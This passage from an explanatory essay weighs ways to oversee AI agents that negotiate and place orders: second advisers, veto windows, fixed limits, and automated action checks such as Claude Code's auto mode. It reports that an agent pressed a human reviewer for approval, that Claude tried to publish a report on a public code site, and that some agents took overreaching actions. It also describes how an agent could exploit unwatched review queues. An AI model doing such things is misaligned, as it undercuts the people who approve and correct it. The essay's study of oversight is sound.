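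The closest evidence comes from the chip game, where players mostly kept their own offers and replies regardless of the Coach's advice. People seem to stick with their first opinions, which protects them from bad advice but also keeps them from benefiting from good advice.

A second adviser, human or AI, could argue against the deal. This addresses one-sided requests, in which an agent recommends its own work and leaves out the drawbacks. The adviser should object only when it finds a problem, because approvers soon ignore an adviser who objects to everything.

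Suppose it objects to 80% of bad orders and 10% of good ones. If 10 orders in 1,000 are bad, it raises 107 objections, of which 8 are right. The manager can concentrate on about a tenth of the orders and still see most of the bad ones. But 93% of the objections are false alarms, so she may stop taking them seriously.

How the adviser presents an objection probably matters too. Felder and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, right or wrong, while seeing its sources helped them judge when to rely on it. An objection such as "The warehouse has space for 15 more units", with a link to the stock system, is therefore more useful than a paragraph of general doubts. The second adviser should also collect its own facts instead of relying on the first agent's summary.

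### Veto windows and limits that no approval can lift

Some remedies are designed for approvers who won't look at every deal. With a *veto window*, a deal takes effect after a set time unless the approver stops it. Zhu and colleagues propose a queue that displays each deal with the agent's reasons and then releases it automatically, so a slow approver doesn't hold up good deals. They haven't tested it, and they warn that users who feel they must check everything in the queue will lose the benefit of delegating.

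Whether to treat silence as approval depends on the average value of the deals the approver doesn't see. Suppose again that the manager takes two hours on average to look at a request, so she misses 37% of requests that stay open for two hours. The missed orders go through under a veto window and lapse under ordinary approval. If 99 orders in 100 are good and worth $200 each, the veto window is better unless a bad order costs more than about $19,800. A longer window reduces the number of missed orders but doesn't change that threshold.

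The calculation assumes that the supplier doesn't exploit the window. If its agent learns that nobody checks the queue on Friday evenings, it will agree to the orders that are worst for the manager's firm then. The manager's agent also has to withhold its acceptance until the window closes, because accepting earlier would bind her firm. The supplier may not want to wait that long.

A firm can block the worst deals by setting limits that no approval can override. The purchasing system could refuse any order above 140 units even if the manager clicks "approve". This protects the firm when she is inattentive or when somebody pressures her. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that pressed a human reviewer for approval and was refused.

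Claude Code's auto mode, in which software checks each action, includes a version of this. According to Anthropic, the check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, which apply even if a user asks for the action. If a built-in prohibition blocks an action, the user can still leave auto mode or run the command herself. Likewise, the manager could phone the supplier and order 170 units, but she would have to do it deliberately.

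Fixed limits are only as reliable as the software that recognises a violation. Software can easily compare an order with a limit of 140 units, but recognising "anything that commits us for more than a year" in a supplier's wording is much harder. When Yan used a language model to sort 120 software tools by what they could do and simulated "never" rules for them, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. A limit can also be wrong. If another supplier fails and the firm suddenly needs 170 units, someone must be able to change the limit, preferably not the person under pressure to approve the order.

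### Should people approve routine deals at all?

Most of the remedies so far keep a person approving deals. The opposing view is that firms should give routine approvals to an automated check if it catches more than people do, and let people set the limits and make the rare large decisions. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is the main evidence for this view. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode as the default to most Claude apps on several paid plans. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

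Yan's experiment also supports this view. The AI model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but the people given the final decision approved 46%.

The manager would also have more time for each order she reviews. If she now spends two minutes on each of 1,000 orders, she could spend 40 minutes on each of the 50 largest instead. That would be a much better use of her judgment, provided that she still practises on some ordinary orders and someone audits a sample of the rest. Otherwise, a small bias toward one supplier could persist for years in orders too small to reach her.

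However, a check needs a standard. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Almost any company would want software to block the attempt, but two firms with identical warehouses could reasonably disagree about an order for 120 units.

The same difficulty appears in Yan's experiment. The model flagged three necessary actions along with the seven overreaching ones, so a system that blocked everything it flagged would have stopped 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. One of the seven was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people who decided on every action allowed. Some may have clicked without thinking, and others may have been glad that the assistant proposed it. The model could detect that the call was outside the task, but not whether the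 user would want it.

The manager can write more of her firm's wishes into the mandate, and software can check orders against them. Someone still has to decide what those wishes are and notice when they change. If the firm decides in June to close the production line, a July order for 100 units will still be within her mandate and pass every check, even though the firm will have no use for the parts.
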